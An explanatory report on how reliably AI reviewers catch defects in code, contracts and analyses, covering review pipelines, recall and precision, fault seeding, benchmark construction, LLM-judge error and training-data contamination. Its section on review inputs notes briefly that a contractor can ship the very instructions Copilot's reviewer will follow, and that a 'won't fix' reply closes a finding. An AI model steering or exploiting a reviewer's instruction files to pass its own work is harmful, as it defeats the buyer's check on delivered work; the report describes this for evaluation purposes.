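# How reliably AI review catches defects in delivered code, contracts and analysis

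## What an AI reviewer does and how its reliability is measured

In AI review, an AI system checks finished work before someone accepts it. The work may be software, a contract, a report or a set of accounts, produced by a person or another AI system. The reviewer is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can read a document or code base and comment on it. A defect is a flaw that makes the work fail its requirements, contradict itself or state something false. A finding is a single statement by the reviewer that a specific defect exists in a specific place.

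Suppose a buyer receives a change to its billing software, a supply contract and an analysis of the market for cold-storage warehouses, and has an AI system review each one before paying. The software change charges customers twice when the payment server responds late. The contract caps the supplier's liability in one clause and removes the cap in another. The analysis projects ten years of growth from a base figure that does not appear in its cited source. The buyer does not yet know about these defects, and wants to know how many such defects the AI reviewer will find and how many of its findings will be wrong.

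### From delivery to verdict

For software, the unit of review is usually a pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept before it joins the rest of the code. The smallest input a reviewer can get is the diff, the list of lines added and removed. Most early AI reviewers got the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its own engineers and customers. That is fast, but it doesn't show the model how the change interacts with the rest of the program. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents, which are models that can take a series of actions with tools, with a fuller input. Each agent got a snapshot of the whole repository from before the change, the history up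 to that point, the producer's title and description, and the change itself, but was not told that there was a bug.

The reviewer also needs to know what the work is supposed to do. For code, it gets this from the description of the change and from instruction files in the repository. According to the code-hosting company GitHub, its Copilot reviewer reads those files from the branch with the proposed change, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them. A contractor can therefore include in a delivery the instructions that Copilot will use to review it.

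Contract review depends even more on requirements from outside the document, since a liability cap that suits the supplier may be unacceptable to the customer. Anthropic's *review-contract*, a set of instructions for its Claude models, starts with questions about which side the user is on, the deadline and the user's main concerns. The model then looks for a playbook, which is the organization's own list of preferred terms, tolerable ranges and triggers for calling in senior counsel. Without a playbook, the model can apply general commercial standards but must note that it did so. *ContractEval* (2025) uses a narrower set-up, in which the model gets the full contract and a fixed question for each type of clause, and answers "no related clause" if it finds nothing. For the market analysis, the requirements are the buyer's brief, and the surrounding material is the consultants' data and sources.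 If the buyer uploads only the PDF, the reviewer can check the report only for internal consistency and against what the model learned about warehouses in training.

The reviewer next produces candidate findings. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet-infrastructure company's internal system. The system first removes files it treats as noise, such as dependency lists and machine-generated code, but it keeps database migrations, even those marked as generated, because they change how data is stored. A change of ten lines or fewer then normally goes to one general reviewer and a coordinator, while a large change, or any change to security-sensitive files, goes to up to seven specialists in areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each specialist has a list of things to flag and a list of things to ignore, and labels every finding critical,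 warning or suggestion. Contract review instead follows a checklist of clause types. Anthropic instructs the model to read the whole contract before flagging anything, because a broad limit on liability may reduce the risk from an uncapped indemnity elsewhere. The model must also record whether each clause is present, absent or unusual, since a missing clause can be a defect even though there is no text to flag.

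Most systems then throw away part of what they found. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a product for pull requests, several agents look for different classes of problem in parallel, and a verification step checks their candidates against how the code behaves. The system merges duplicates and ranks the survivors by severity. Cloudflare's coordinator does similar work and drops speculative issues and nitpicks, reading the source code when it is unsure. Trębacz and colleagues give the reasoning behind such filters as a formula. A finding is worth posting when this quantity is positive:

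P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a finding takes $20 of an engineer's time and a false alarm does another $40 of damage in lost trust. If the defect would be worth $300 to catch, the finding should be posted when its probability of being real is above (20 + 40) / (300 + 40), or about 18%. For a defect worth $30, the threshold is 60/70, or about 86%. A filter built this way posts a doubtful but serious finding and holds back a fairly likely but trivial one. Cruder filters ignore the stakes. Under the reviewer instructions in *AACR-Bench* (2026), for example, the model may not flag any issue it is not certain about, so doubtful serious findings are lost too. Both kinds of filter discard some real defects along with the false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues openly accepted that loss, reasoning that developers stop using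 a noisy reviewer. A buyer with one large payment at stake might well prefer a noisier reviewer that discards fewer real defects.

The remaining findings become comments, a verdict or both. Anthropic's code reviewer posts comments on the relevant lines and never approves or blocks anything. Anthropic's instructions for contract review tell the AI to sort clauses into green, yellow and red, propose replacement wording for the yellow and red ones, and recommend that red ones go to senior counsel or another decision-maker. Every Copilot review includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve, but that opinion counts toward the required approvals only if an administrator turns on a setting that is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

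*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes code review as a cycle in which the producer revises the code after receiving comments and resubmits it until the reviewer is satisfied. The producer can influence whether the reviewer is satisfied. In Cloudflare's system, for example, the AI treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix".

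### Reading and executing

Some AI reviewers only read the work, while others also run the program, redo the arithmetic or open the sources. These extra checks can find defects that reading alone could not confirm. In the billing example, a reviewer that only reads the code might notice that it retries a payment without checking whether the first attempt went through. A reviewer that can run the code can also delay the payment server on purpose and count the charges.

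In *The Verification Stack* (2026), OpenHands describes its own AI reviewer, which runs the code it reviews. The agent reads the change, works out which commands, pages or interfaces it affects, and then installs and builds the project. It starts servers, opens a browser and sends requests as a user would, then posts a report with the commands it ran, their output, screenshots and a verdict. If several quite different approaches fail, it reports what it could not verify.

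An AI reviewer that can run code may not do so. Yang and colleagues gave their agents a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where code can run safely, but the agents still spent most of their turns reading and searching. Configuration can also restrict what a reviewer runs. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested OpenAI's security scanner in one set-up with web search and network access off and with instructions not to start long builds or tests. A buyer therefore needs to know what the reviewer did on a given delivery, and a log of its commands is better evidence of that than a product page.

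For contracts, the equivalent of execution is looking up the law, the referenced schedule or the other agreements between the parties. Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, a contract reviewer inside Word, does not consult live legal databases or, by default, adjust to the jurisdiction. Its citations link to the wording of the document under review, so they help a lawyer check whether the agent read a clause correctly, but not whether a court would enforce it.

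In the market analysis, a reader can spot that the summary gives the market size as $4 billion and the appendix gives it as $5 billion. If both give the same wrong number, only a reviewer that opens the cited source will find the error.

### Recall, precision and F1

Scoring a reviewer requires an answer key, which is a list of the defects in the work. Researchers can build one from bugs that people found and fixed in real projects, as Yang and colleagues did, or they can plant defects on purpose. They then compare the reviewer's findings with the key.

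*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) sets out the standard measures for code review. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of actual defects that the reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real defects. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the table below, two imaginary reviewers check the same work, which contains 40 defects, and each real finding concerns a different defect.

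| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the work | 40 | 40 |
| Findings reported | 50 | 20 |
| Findings that are real defects | 24 | 16 |
| False findings | 26 | 4 |
| Defects missed | 16 | 24 |
| Recall | 24/40 = 60% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Precision | 24/50 = 48% | 16/20 = 80% |
| F1 | 53% | 53% |

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is low whenever precision or recall is low. A reviewer that reported 1,000 findings and caught all 40 defects would have perfect recall but 4% precision, for an F1 of just under 8%. F1 also gives a missed defect and a false finding equal weight, which is why A and B tie. Few buyers would see the two as equal, since B wastes almost none of their time on false findings but leaves 50% more defects in the work than A does. F1 also ignores how serious each defect is, so Kumar and colleagues compute a second version in which a critical finding counts four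 times as much as a medium one.

All of these numbers depend on what counts as a match. Kumar and colleagues accept a finding automatically if it names the right file, falls within five lines of the known defect and is of a compatible type. A language model judges the unclear cases and can award half a point. Yang and colleagues use three such judges and take the majority vote. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns each human reviewer's comment into a test that fails on the submitted code and passes once someone fixes the problem. A vague remark such as "payment handling looks fragile" might satisfy a lenient judge but would not help an engineer make such a test pass.

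Reliability also depends on how many of the reviewer's findings the buyer reads. Yang and colleagues report recall at k, the share of tasks in which the known bug appears among the reviewer's k most severe findings. A buyer who reads only the top five will miss a bug ranked twelfth, even though the reviewer found it.

Measured precision can understate a reviewer's true precision, because answer keys are rarely complete. If the reviewer reports a real defect that is missing from the key, the scorer marks it as false. In *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, a study of AI reviews of research papers, Jin (2026) calls unmatched concerns "phantoms" and cautions that they can be legitimate points that the human reviewers did not raise.

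### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, can rank a reviewer that finds most defects below one that finds none. Suppose the buyer's deliveries consist of 1,000 items that a reviewer can judge separately (functions, clauses, factual statements), and 40 of them contain one defect each. Reviewer A finds 24 of the 40 defects and raises its 26 false findings on 26 different sound items. It judges 24 defective items and 934 sound ones correctly, so its accuracy is 95.8%. A program that approved every item without checking would be 96% accurate.

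The false-alarm rate is the share of defect-free items in which the reviewer reports a defect. Reviewer A's rate is only 26/960, or 2.7%, but the same 26 mistakes bring its precision down to 48%. Because defect-free items outnumber defective ones by 24 to 1, even a low false-alarm rate produces about as many false findings as real ones.

Precision therefore does not carry over from one body of work to another. If Reviewer A checks cleaner work, with 10 defects in 1,000 items, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it makes about 6 real findings and 27 false ones, and its precision falls to about 18%. A published precision figure from a test set full of bugs will overstate a reviewer's precision on work with few defects. Some tests do not measure precision on ordinary work; *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* states this limit about its own benchmark.

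### Findings and approvals

An AI reviewer needs a rule for turning a list of findings into a single decision on whether to approve the work. Cloudflare's rule favors approval. Only a critical finding or a risk to production blocks a change, and a change with a single warning is approved with a comment. Meta uses a stricter rule for changes that no human will review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewing model must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or the removal of dead code. Any sign of a bug disqualifies the change. A change whose only finding is a real bug rated as a warning would therefore pass Cloudflare's rule but fail Meta's.

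Even with a fixed rule for reaching a verdict, a reviewer's score on verdicts can differ widely from its score on finding individual defects. Consider a reviewer that catches each defect with 60% probability, independently of the others, and a buyer who refuses any delivery with at least one real finding. Ignoring false alarms, the buyer will refuse a contract with five defects 99% of the time, even though the reviewer misses two of the five on average. A contract with a single defect will pass 40% of the time. The same reviewer can therefore seem excellent or mediocre at verdicts, depending on how many defects the test contracts contain.

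A reviewer can also score well on verdicts for bad reasons. Jin notes that a system can reach moderate verdict accuracy by rejecting almost everything. It can reach the right verdict on the wrong grounds, or notice a real weakness and misjudge its importance. Other reviewers list most of the true problems but reject sound work because they exaggerate minor ones. Many systems give no explicit verdict, so Jin had to infer one from the review's tone and counted ambiguous cases as rejections. Studies such as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) score judgments on whether code meets its requirements, while Yang and colleagues measure recall on known bugs, so a buyer cannot substitute one score for the other.

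An empty list of findings is the hardest output to interpret. The work may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed a defect, filtered out the finding, skipped the file, or failed to finish. When Anthropic's code reviewer crashes or runs out of time, it posts no findings and blocks nothing. The buyer would learn that the review had failed from the title of the status check.

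## Measuring detection with planted defects

A buyer cannot work out a reviewer's recall from ordinary deliveries, because nobody knows how many defects they contain. The buyer can estimate it with fault seeding, in which someone plants known defects, or seeds, in a copy of the work and the AI system reviews the copy with no hint that they are there. The share of seeds the system finds is an estimate of its recall on natural defects, the ones the producer left behind.

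Harlan Mills of IBM suggested the method in the 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a Polytechnic Institute of New York report for the US Air Force, credits him and traces the method to a way of counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, tags them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the tagged fish probably make up about a fifth of the lake's population. Seeding skips the first catch and adds marked fish from outside instead.

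### The seeding estimator

Let S be the number of seeds planted and s the number that the reviewer finds. Let n be the number of natural defects it finds, and N the unknown number of natural defects in the work. If the reviewer finds natural defects as often as it finds seeds, the two shares should be about equal:

s / S ≈ n / N, and therefore N ≈ n × S / s

Suppose the buyer plants 20 defects in a copy of its billing software, and the reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 natural defects. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 natural defects, which means the reviewer missed 10. The formula fails if the reviewer finds none of the planted defects, because it then divides by zero. The 1977 report also gives a modified version that avoids this by adding one to each count. In this example, it estimates about 39 natural defects.

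Someone has to confirm the 30 natural defects first, because false findings make the work look worse than it is. If 6 of the 30 are false, the estimate drops from 40 to 32.

Chance matters more than the neat arithmetic suggests. A reviewer that finds 15 of 20 seeds has a measured recall of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%. Dividing the 30 natural defects by each end of that interval gives a total between about 34 and 56, so the reviewer may have missed 4 defects or 26. More seeds narrow the range, though slowly:

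| Seeds planted | Seeds found | 95% interval for recall | Estimated natural defects, if the reviewer found 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% | 34 to 56 |
| 40 | 30 | 60% to 86% | 35 to 50 |
| 100 | 75 | 66% to 82% | 36 to 46 |
| 200 | 150 | 69% to 80% | 37 to 44 |

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because luck also affects how many natural defects the reviewer finds. When counts are small, finding one more or one fewer marked error can change the estimate a lot. In an example from the 1977 report, a program has 100 errors, 20 of them marked, and a second search finds 25. If 5 of those 25 are marked, the estimate is 100, which is correct. The nearest other possible estimates are 125, if 4 are marked, and 83, if 6 are.

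### Whether seeds are as hard to find as natural defects

This all assumes that planted defects are as easy or hard to find as natural ones. The 1977 report calls its starting point "the rash assumption that basically the process works", and says that some errors are probably easy for anyone to find while others are consistently hard to find.

If the seeds are too easy to find, the method makes a delivery look safer than it is. Suppose a reviewer finds 75% of the seeds and 30 natural defects. The method then estimates that there are 40 natural defects and that the reviewer missed 10. If the reviewer actually found only half of the natural defects, there are 60 and it missed 30. Seeds that are too hard make the delivery look less safe than it is. If the reviewer actually found 90% of the natural defects, it missed only about 3.

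Sorting defects by difficulty gives the buyer a better estimate of how many remain and shows where to look for them. Two of the three models in the 1977 report do this, and the method is easy to apply here. Suppose 10 of the 20 seeds are visible within a single file and the other 10 depend on two files together. The reviewer finds all of the single-file seeds and half of the cross-file seeds. Of its 30 natural findings, 12 are single-file defects and 18 are cross-file defects. The pooled formula still estimates 40 natural defects, with 10 left to find. Estimating each category separately gives a total of 12 + 36 = 48, with 18 left to find, all of them cross-file defects.

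The best evidence on how realistic planted defects are comes from mutation testing, a way of checking the quality of a program's tests. In the procedure described in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013), a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with exactly one small change, such as adding 1 to a constant or swapping one variable for another. The tests then run on every mutant, and the share of mutants that fail a test measures how thorough the tests are.

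Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared such mutants with real faults in programs that had large pools of tests. The mutants were about as easy to detect as the real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs and found that tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. About 73% of the real faults had a counterpart among common types of mutant. Many of the rest involved a changed algorithm or deleted code, which a one-symbol edit does not imitate.

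So small automatic edits are a fair stand-in for small slips, at least for evaluating a set of tests. It is less clear how well they work for evaluating an AI reviewer. Tests respond only to what a program does, whereas a language model also reads the text and may notice a plus sign only because every similar line has a minus. Natural defects are also often omissions, such as missing code for a late payment response or a missing clause on data protection. Measuring recall on these requires deleting material as well as altering it.

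A planted change may also turn out not to be a defect. In code, an equivalent mutant is a changed program that behaves exactly like the original, so no test can catch it. Similarly, deleting a contract sentence that merely repeats another clause does no harm, so a reviewer is right to ignore the deletion. Such changes make recall look too low if they stay in the answer key.

### Building the answer key

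People can plant the defects by hand, as OpenAI did in 2024 for CriticGPT, an early model for criticizing code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues) describes the method. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as though they had just found it in review. The person who plants a bug knows exactly where it is and why it matters, so the answer key is clear. But the work takes skilled people's time, and the planted bugs reflect what the contractors thought a subtle bug looked like.

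Planting defects takes far less work with a language model. *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*, by the code-review vendor Qodo, describes one example. Qodo took 100 merged pull requests from active open-source projects, excluding any that had needed a quick follow-up fix. A model inserted violations of each project's coding rules, then added one to three functional bugs per pull request. Qodo also added any natural defects it noticed to the answer key, which ended up with 580 entries. At most 300 of these can be planted functional bugs, so at least 280 are something else, largely breaches of coding rules. The overall score therefore doesn't measure recall on functional bugs such as double charging, which may be a buyer's main concern.

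Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, objects that Qodo used a model both to invent the defects and to judge the answers, and that there is no evidence the invented bugs are as subtle as real ones. Jai writes for DeepSource, a competitor, but the objection is sound. Using a model to plant defects does work well when the defects are easy to define. Outside code, Clanuwat (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted logical contradictions into conference papers, so each error was an unambiguous target. The same approach would suit the warehouse analysis, where a tester could change a growth rate in the summary but not in the appendix.

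A test can use real past bugs instead of invented defects. For its *AI Code Review Benchmarks* (2025), Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, picked 50 bug fixes from five open-source projects and traced each bug to the change that introduced it. It then resubmitted that change as a separate pull request for each of five competing tools. Because these bugs got past the original developers, they may be harder to catch than the average defect in a fresh delivery. The answer key also omits bugs that nobody ever found, and because it lists only one bug per change, anything else a tool finds goes unscored.

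Another source is the comments human reviewers wrote at the time. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes how the software company LangChain built an answer key from trusted reviewers' comments on its own code. Many comments were questions or quibbles, so LangChain used a language model to flag weak ones and then checked the rest by hand, which left 64 issues in 59 tasks. Some issues depend on company rules, such as never deleting a customer's record without checking which customer it belongs to. With a basic set-up and no instructions specific to review, the strongest models found only about 30% of the issues. This kind of key measures how far the AI agrees with good human reviewers, and it omits any defects they missed.

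*Code Review Agent Benchmark* derives executable tests from human comments, so nobody has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. However, these tests cover only some kinds of defects. A test can confirm that the billing code charges twice but not that a function is needlessly hard to maintain, and no one can run a test on an indemnity clause.

Some vendors use developers' reactions in place of an answer key. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) paired 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit with what developers did next, and found that developers accepted 36.4% of them. The acceptance rate helps in judging whether a tool wastes time, but it doesn't measure precision, because a busy developer may ignore a correct comment or accept a harmless suggestion. It doesn't measure recall either, because a defect that the tool missed produces no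 comment.

### How scoring changes the result

Greptile reported that its tool caught 82% of the 50 bugs in its own July 2025 test, while the runner-up, Cursor's Bugbot, caught 58%. A bug counted as caught only if the tool commented on the faulty line and explained the impact, and false alarms did not lower the score. Augment Code, another vendor, later ran its own evaluation on the same 50 changes, and Jai reports that Greptile scored 45% in it.

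Sampling error alone does not explain the gap, since Greptile's 82% (41 of 50 bugs) has a 95% interval of 69% to 90%. Augment changed the answer key by reviewing the pull requests by hand and adding issues missing from the original, so each score can be correct for its own key. As a hypothetical example, if a tool finds 41 of the 50 original bugs but only 4 of 50 added issues, its recall falls from 82% to 45% with no change in the tool. The products may also have changed between the two runs, and each company decided for itself which borderline matches to count.

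Several benchmarks of AI code review reuse the same 50 pull requests. Martian, which sells none of the products it ranks, uses them for the fixed half of its *Code Review Benchmark* and labels every entry in its answer key by severity. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* counts 173 entries in that key, about three and a half per pull request, compared with one in Greptile's. Qodo points out that a new ranking built on these tests is not an independent replication. All the code comes from five projects, so a tool that happens to suit them will do well on every version.

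GitHub released a larger test, ReviewBench, in October 2026. It is unrelated to LangChain's benchmark of the same name. In *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), the company describes GitHub's test as a set of representative pull requests with an answer key drawn from several sources. The test contains 219 pull requests, according to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026). At a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in the key, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model set-up.

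Combining sources makes an answer key more complete, but it can also inflate the score of any reviewer whose findings went into it. Suppose a change has 10 defects. The vendor's AI finds 6 and human reviewers find 3, including 2 that the AI also found, so the combined key has 7 entries. The AI scores 6 out of 7, or 86%, but its real recall is 60%, because the key omits the three defects that nobody found. A buyer reading a score from a combined key should therefore ask how many entries came from the product under test.

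GitHub also used ReviewBench, along with live experiments, to develop the current versions of Copilot's reviewer. This is a sensible use of a benchmark, but once a company has chosen settings because they score well on a test, that score no longer shows how the product will do on unfamiliar work.

### Errors by the judge

Most of these benchmarks use a language model, known as an LLM judge, for the matching. Qodo gives credit only if the comment describes the right problem and points to the right file and line, while LangChain checks whether the reviewer found the same underlying problem in the same code path. Even with strict rules, the judge makes mistakes, and they do not cancel out.

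Suppose the judge recognizes 95% of real catches but also gives credit for 20% of the defects that the reviewer missed, perhaps because a vague remark landed near the right line. A reviewer with a true recall of 80% will score 80%. One with a true recall of 50% will score 57.5%, and one with 20% will score 35%. A lenient judge therefore helps weak reviewers most and makes products look more alike than they are. If a is the share of real catches the judge accepts and b is the share of misses it wrongly accepts, the buyer can undo the distortion:

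true recall = (measured recall − b) / (a − b)

If measured recall is 60%, the error rates above give a true recall of 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. A person has to check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate a and b. According to Qodo, Martian acknowledges in its documentation that nobody has formally calibrated its judges against human decisions. DeepSource took a simpler precaution in its security benchmark by hiding the tools' names from the judge.

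### Leaked answers and clean controls

An AI reviewer may also score well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Many tests of AI security reviewers use deliberately vulnerable programs such as OWASP Juice Shop and WebGoat. Harloff (2026) points out in *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers* that developers have been publishing and copying these programs for a decade, so they are in the training data. A private test with unseen bugs found recall as low as 32.5%. Harloff is the technology chief of the security company Dam Secure and has an interest in the conclusion, but the problem is real. It also affects tests that replay old bugs from public projects, because the fixes are public too, often with a discussion of what went wrong.

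A model is unlikely to have seen a planted defect in training, since nobody has published it, but it may have seen the document around it. If a tester alters one line of a well-known program or a standard contract form, a model that has memorized the original may flag the change without identifying why it matters. Planting defects in private work avoids most of this problem.

To measure false alarms, the tester also needs clean controls, items that should contain no defects. Truly clean work is hard to find. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, four maintainers of open-source projects judged 296 changes written by AI and, as a control, 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Either the merged work had real problems or the maintainers'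 standards varied from one occasion to the next, and probably both. If an AI reviewer raises an issue in "clean" work, someone has to check the issue before counting it as a false alarm.

A reviewer may flag the clause containing a planted defect for an unrelated reason. Running the reviewer on the control also tests for this. If it makes the same comment on the untouched version, it has not found the defect.

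### A test a buyer can run

A buyer with a few dozen past deliveries can carry out a useful test in-house. The following procedure works for code, contracts and reports:

1. Collect about 30 recent private deliveries and copy each one twice. One copy will get seeds and the other will stay as it is.
2. Write 40 seeds based on defects that have cost the company money before: a retry that charges a customer again, a liability cap that a later clause removes, a market figure that does not match its source. Include some deletions. For each seed, note its location, its severity, what a correct finding must say, and whether the reviewer would need a second passage or an outside source to notice it.
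3. Have a second person confirm that every seed is really a defect and that nothing about the formatting gives it away.
4. Plant only one or two seeds in each copy. In LangChain's tests, Hollon saw two models settle on a few findings and stop, so a document stuffed with seeds could make recall look worse than it would be on ordinary work.
5. Decide what counts as a catch before running anything, including how far down the list of findings staff will read in daily use.
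6. Review both copies of every delivery in random order and in separate sessions, with the same model, instructions and access to files as in normal use.
7. Let an LLM judge propose the matches, but have a person check every critical seed and a sample of the rest.
8. Work out recall separately for each type and severity of defect, with its interval. Even 10 out of 10 critical seeds is compatible with a true recall of 72%. Then count the false alarms in the untouched copies. If there are none in 30 copies, the rate could still be as high as about 10%.

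Each quarter, the buyer can then plant fresh seeds in copies of incoming deliveries and apply the estimator to all the reviewer's findings. If the reviewer finds 30 of 40 seeds and 24 confirmed natural defects, the estimate is 32 natural defects in all, so about 8 remain. Based on the interval for recall, the number left is between 4 and 16. For a single short contract with two or three findings, the estimate would be too rough to use, and the buyer is better off with the recall figure from the larger test. A later section covers another estimate, which compares two reviewers' findings and needs no seeds. Because a vendor can change the underlying model at any time, the buyer should repeat the test after every announced update and retire any seeds that the vendor may have seen.

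The seeded copies have to be deleted afterwards. In a worked example by Cameron, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 natural ones, which implies 300 natural faults in all. The program still contains 81 natural faults and 27 seeded ones, so a quarter of the remaining faults were planted for the test.

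## How many bugs AI code review finds

In independent tests on real pull requests, AI reviewers have caught from under a fifth to about two thirds of the known problems. Much of that spread comes from how the testers chose the problems. Some used comments that human reviewers had made, so their tests measure how often an AI raises the same points as a person. Others used bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is more useful to a buyer for judging what an AI adds as a second check.

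### Problems that human reviewers raised

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had requested about 950 changes across half of them and no substantive changes in the other half. From the second half, the researchers removed any pull request that a later fix had linked to a missed bug. A language model judged whether each AI finding described the same problem as a requested change, and its decisions agreed closely with those of three human experts.

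The 2026 edition of the study compares 16 models, all run in the same review tool, PR-Review. GPT-5 had the highest recall, 36%, and a precision of 15%. It produced about 2,320 findings, which matched roughly 340 of the requested changes.

Those figures cover matters of taste as well as bugs. Only 32% of the requested changes affected what the program does. The rest concerned naming, code organization, other ways to write something that already worked, and the like. In the same tool, GPT-5 found 65% of the changes that affected behavior, while GPT-4o, an older model, found 44%. Their precision was almost the same, at 15% for GPT-5 and 16% for GPT-4o.

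*Code Review Agent Benchmark* uses a stricter standard for catching a defect. Its dataset, c-CRAB, contains 234 tests based on human comments on 184 pull requests. A coding agent revised each pull request using the AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer got credit only if the revised code passed the test. Claude Code passed 32% of the tests, Devin 25%, PR-Agent 23% and Codex 20%. For 41.5% of the tests, at least one of the four passed. Human reviewers scored 100% only because the researchers had excluded comments that didn't lead the same coding agent to a passing fix.

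A reviewer can notice the right problem and still fail such a test. In one pull request, a human reviewer wanted to replace a length-limited text field with an unlimited one. Claude Code also noticed the limit but suggested raising it, so the revised code failed the test. Most of the tests (82%) inspect the code's text instead of running it, so they can depend on the particular fix the human had in mind. On the 42 tests that do run the code, three of the tools scored 38% and Devin scored 31%.

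These studies differ on how many unmatched findings are false. Two annotators read 92 of the AI comments in c-CRAB and judged 84% useful. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 unmatched findings about program behavior and judged most of them bad. In nearly half, the AI had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it warned that one line could crash on the wrong type of data, although the same pull request guaranteed the right type. But those 100 findings came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, and "useful" in c-CRAB includes any sensible suggestion. The 15% precision in SWR-Bench is probably too low an estimate for a reviewer's findings as a whole, and 84% is certainly too high an estimate of the share that identify bugs.

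### Bugs that human reviewers let through

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses bugs that open-source developers had fixed, each traced back to the pull request that introduced it. The researchers used a model to screen out bugs that a careful reviewer could not have caught, then checked the rest by hand, leaving 174. GPT-5.2 found 47 of these (27%) after reading the description and the diff once. When told to go back and look for anything it had missed, it found 57 in total (33%). Precision was only 4% to 5%, largely because the answer key has just one bug per pull request.

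A much larger test measured Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kernel developers review each other's proposed changes, called patches, on public mailing lists before a maintainer accepts them. When someone later repairs a bug, a "Fixes:" tag on the repair names the patch that caused it. Sashiko's developers took the latest 1,000 repairs with such tags, without filtering them, and tested whether Sashiko could find the bugs. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6%, according to the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, the project's public documentation. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

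Sashiko's score is well above those in CR-Bench, even though nobody had removed the bugs that are impossible to spot in review. One likely reason is that Sashiko does far more work on each patch. It first examines the patch in seven stages:

1. the purpose of the change and any flaws in its design
2. whether the code does what its description claims
3. the order in which the code executes, including error handling
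4. memory and other resources
5. locking, which stops parts of the kernel from interfering with each other
6. security
7. the way the code controls hardware

Four more stages merge duplicates, check each concern against the code, estimate its severity and write the email. Sashiko can also consult related files and earlier patches, whereas the agents in CR-Bench worked from the diff. The score calls for caution because the documentation gives no rule for what counted as finding a bug, and because the fixes are public, so Gemini may have seen some of them in training.

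The developers suggest that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above human level, because human reviewers had passed every one of these bugs. That comparison is unfair to the humans. A sample made up entirely of their misses gives them a score of zero, just as c-CRAB's sample of their catches gives them 100%. The test does not show whether Sashiko would have found the bugs that people caught. It shows what an AI can add after human review. If people catch a share *h* of the bugs and the AI catches 53.6% of the rest, the two together catch:

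*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.536

Controlled experiments suggest that *h* is lower than many buyers might expect. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, Myers (1978) gave 59 experienced professionals a short program with 15 known errors. On average they found about a third of the errors, and teams that inspected the code did about as well as people who ran tests. Pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings did best. Capers Jones estimated from industry data, reprinted in McConnell's *Code Complete* (2004), that informal code reviews typically find 25% of defects and that formal inspections, in which a prepared team goes through the code together, typically find 60%.

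Under those two estimates, adding Sashiko would raise the total from 25% to 65%, or from 60% to 81%. This assumes that developers correctly fix everything it finds, and that bugs nobody has noticed yet are as easy to find as the ones in the test. Even so, an AI that catches half of the bugs people miss is valuable as a second reviewer, whether or not it could replace human reviewers.

### Sashiko's false alarms

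Sashiko's developers put its false-positive rate "well within" 20% and say most of those cases are debatable. This estimate rests on a limited number of manual checks, so it is much weaker evidence than the 53.6% figure. Roman Gushchin announced the system on March 17, 2026, and discussed false positives the next day in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026), a reply to early feedback. The announcement had asked for better benchmarks, including a vetted set of bug-free patches on which any complaint would be a false positive.

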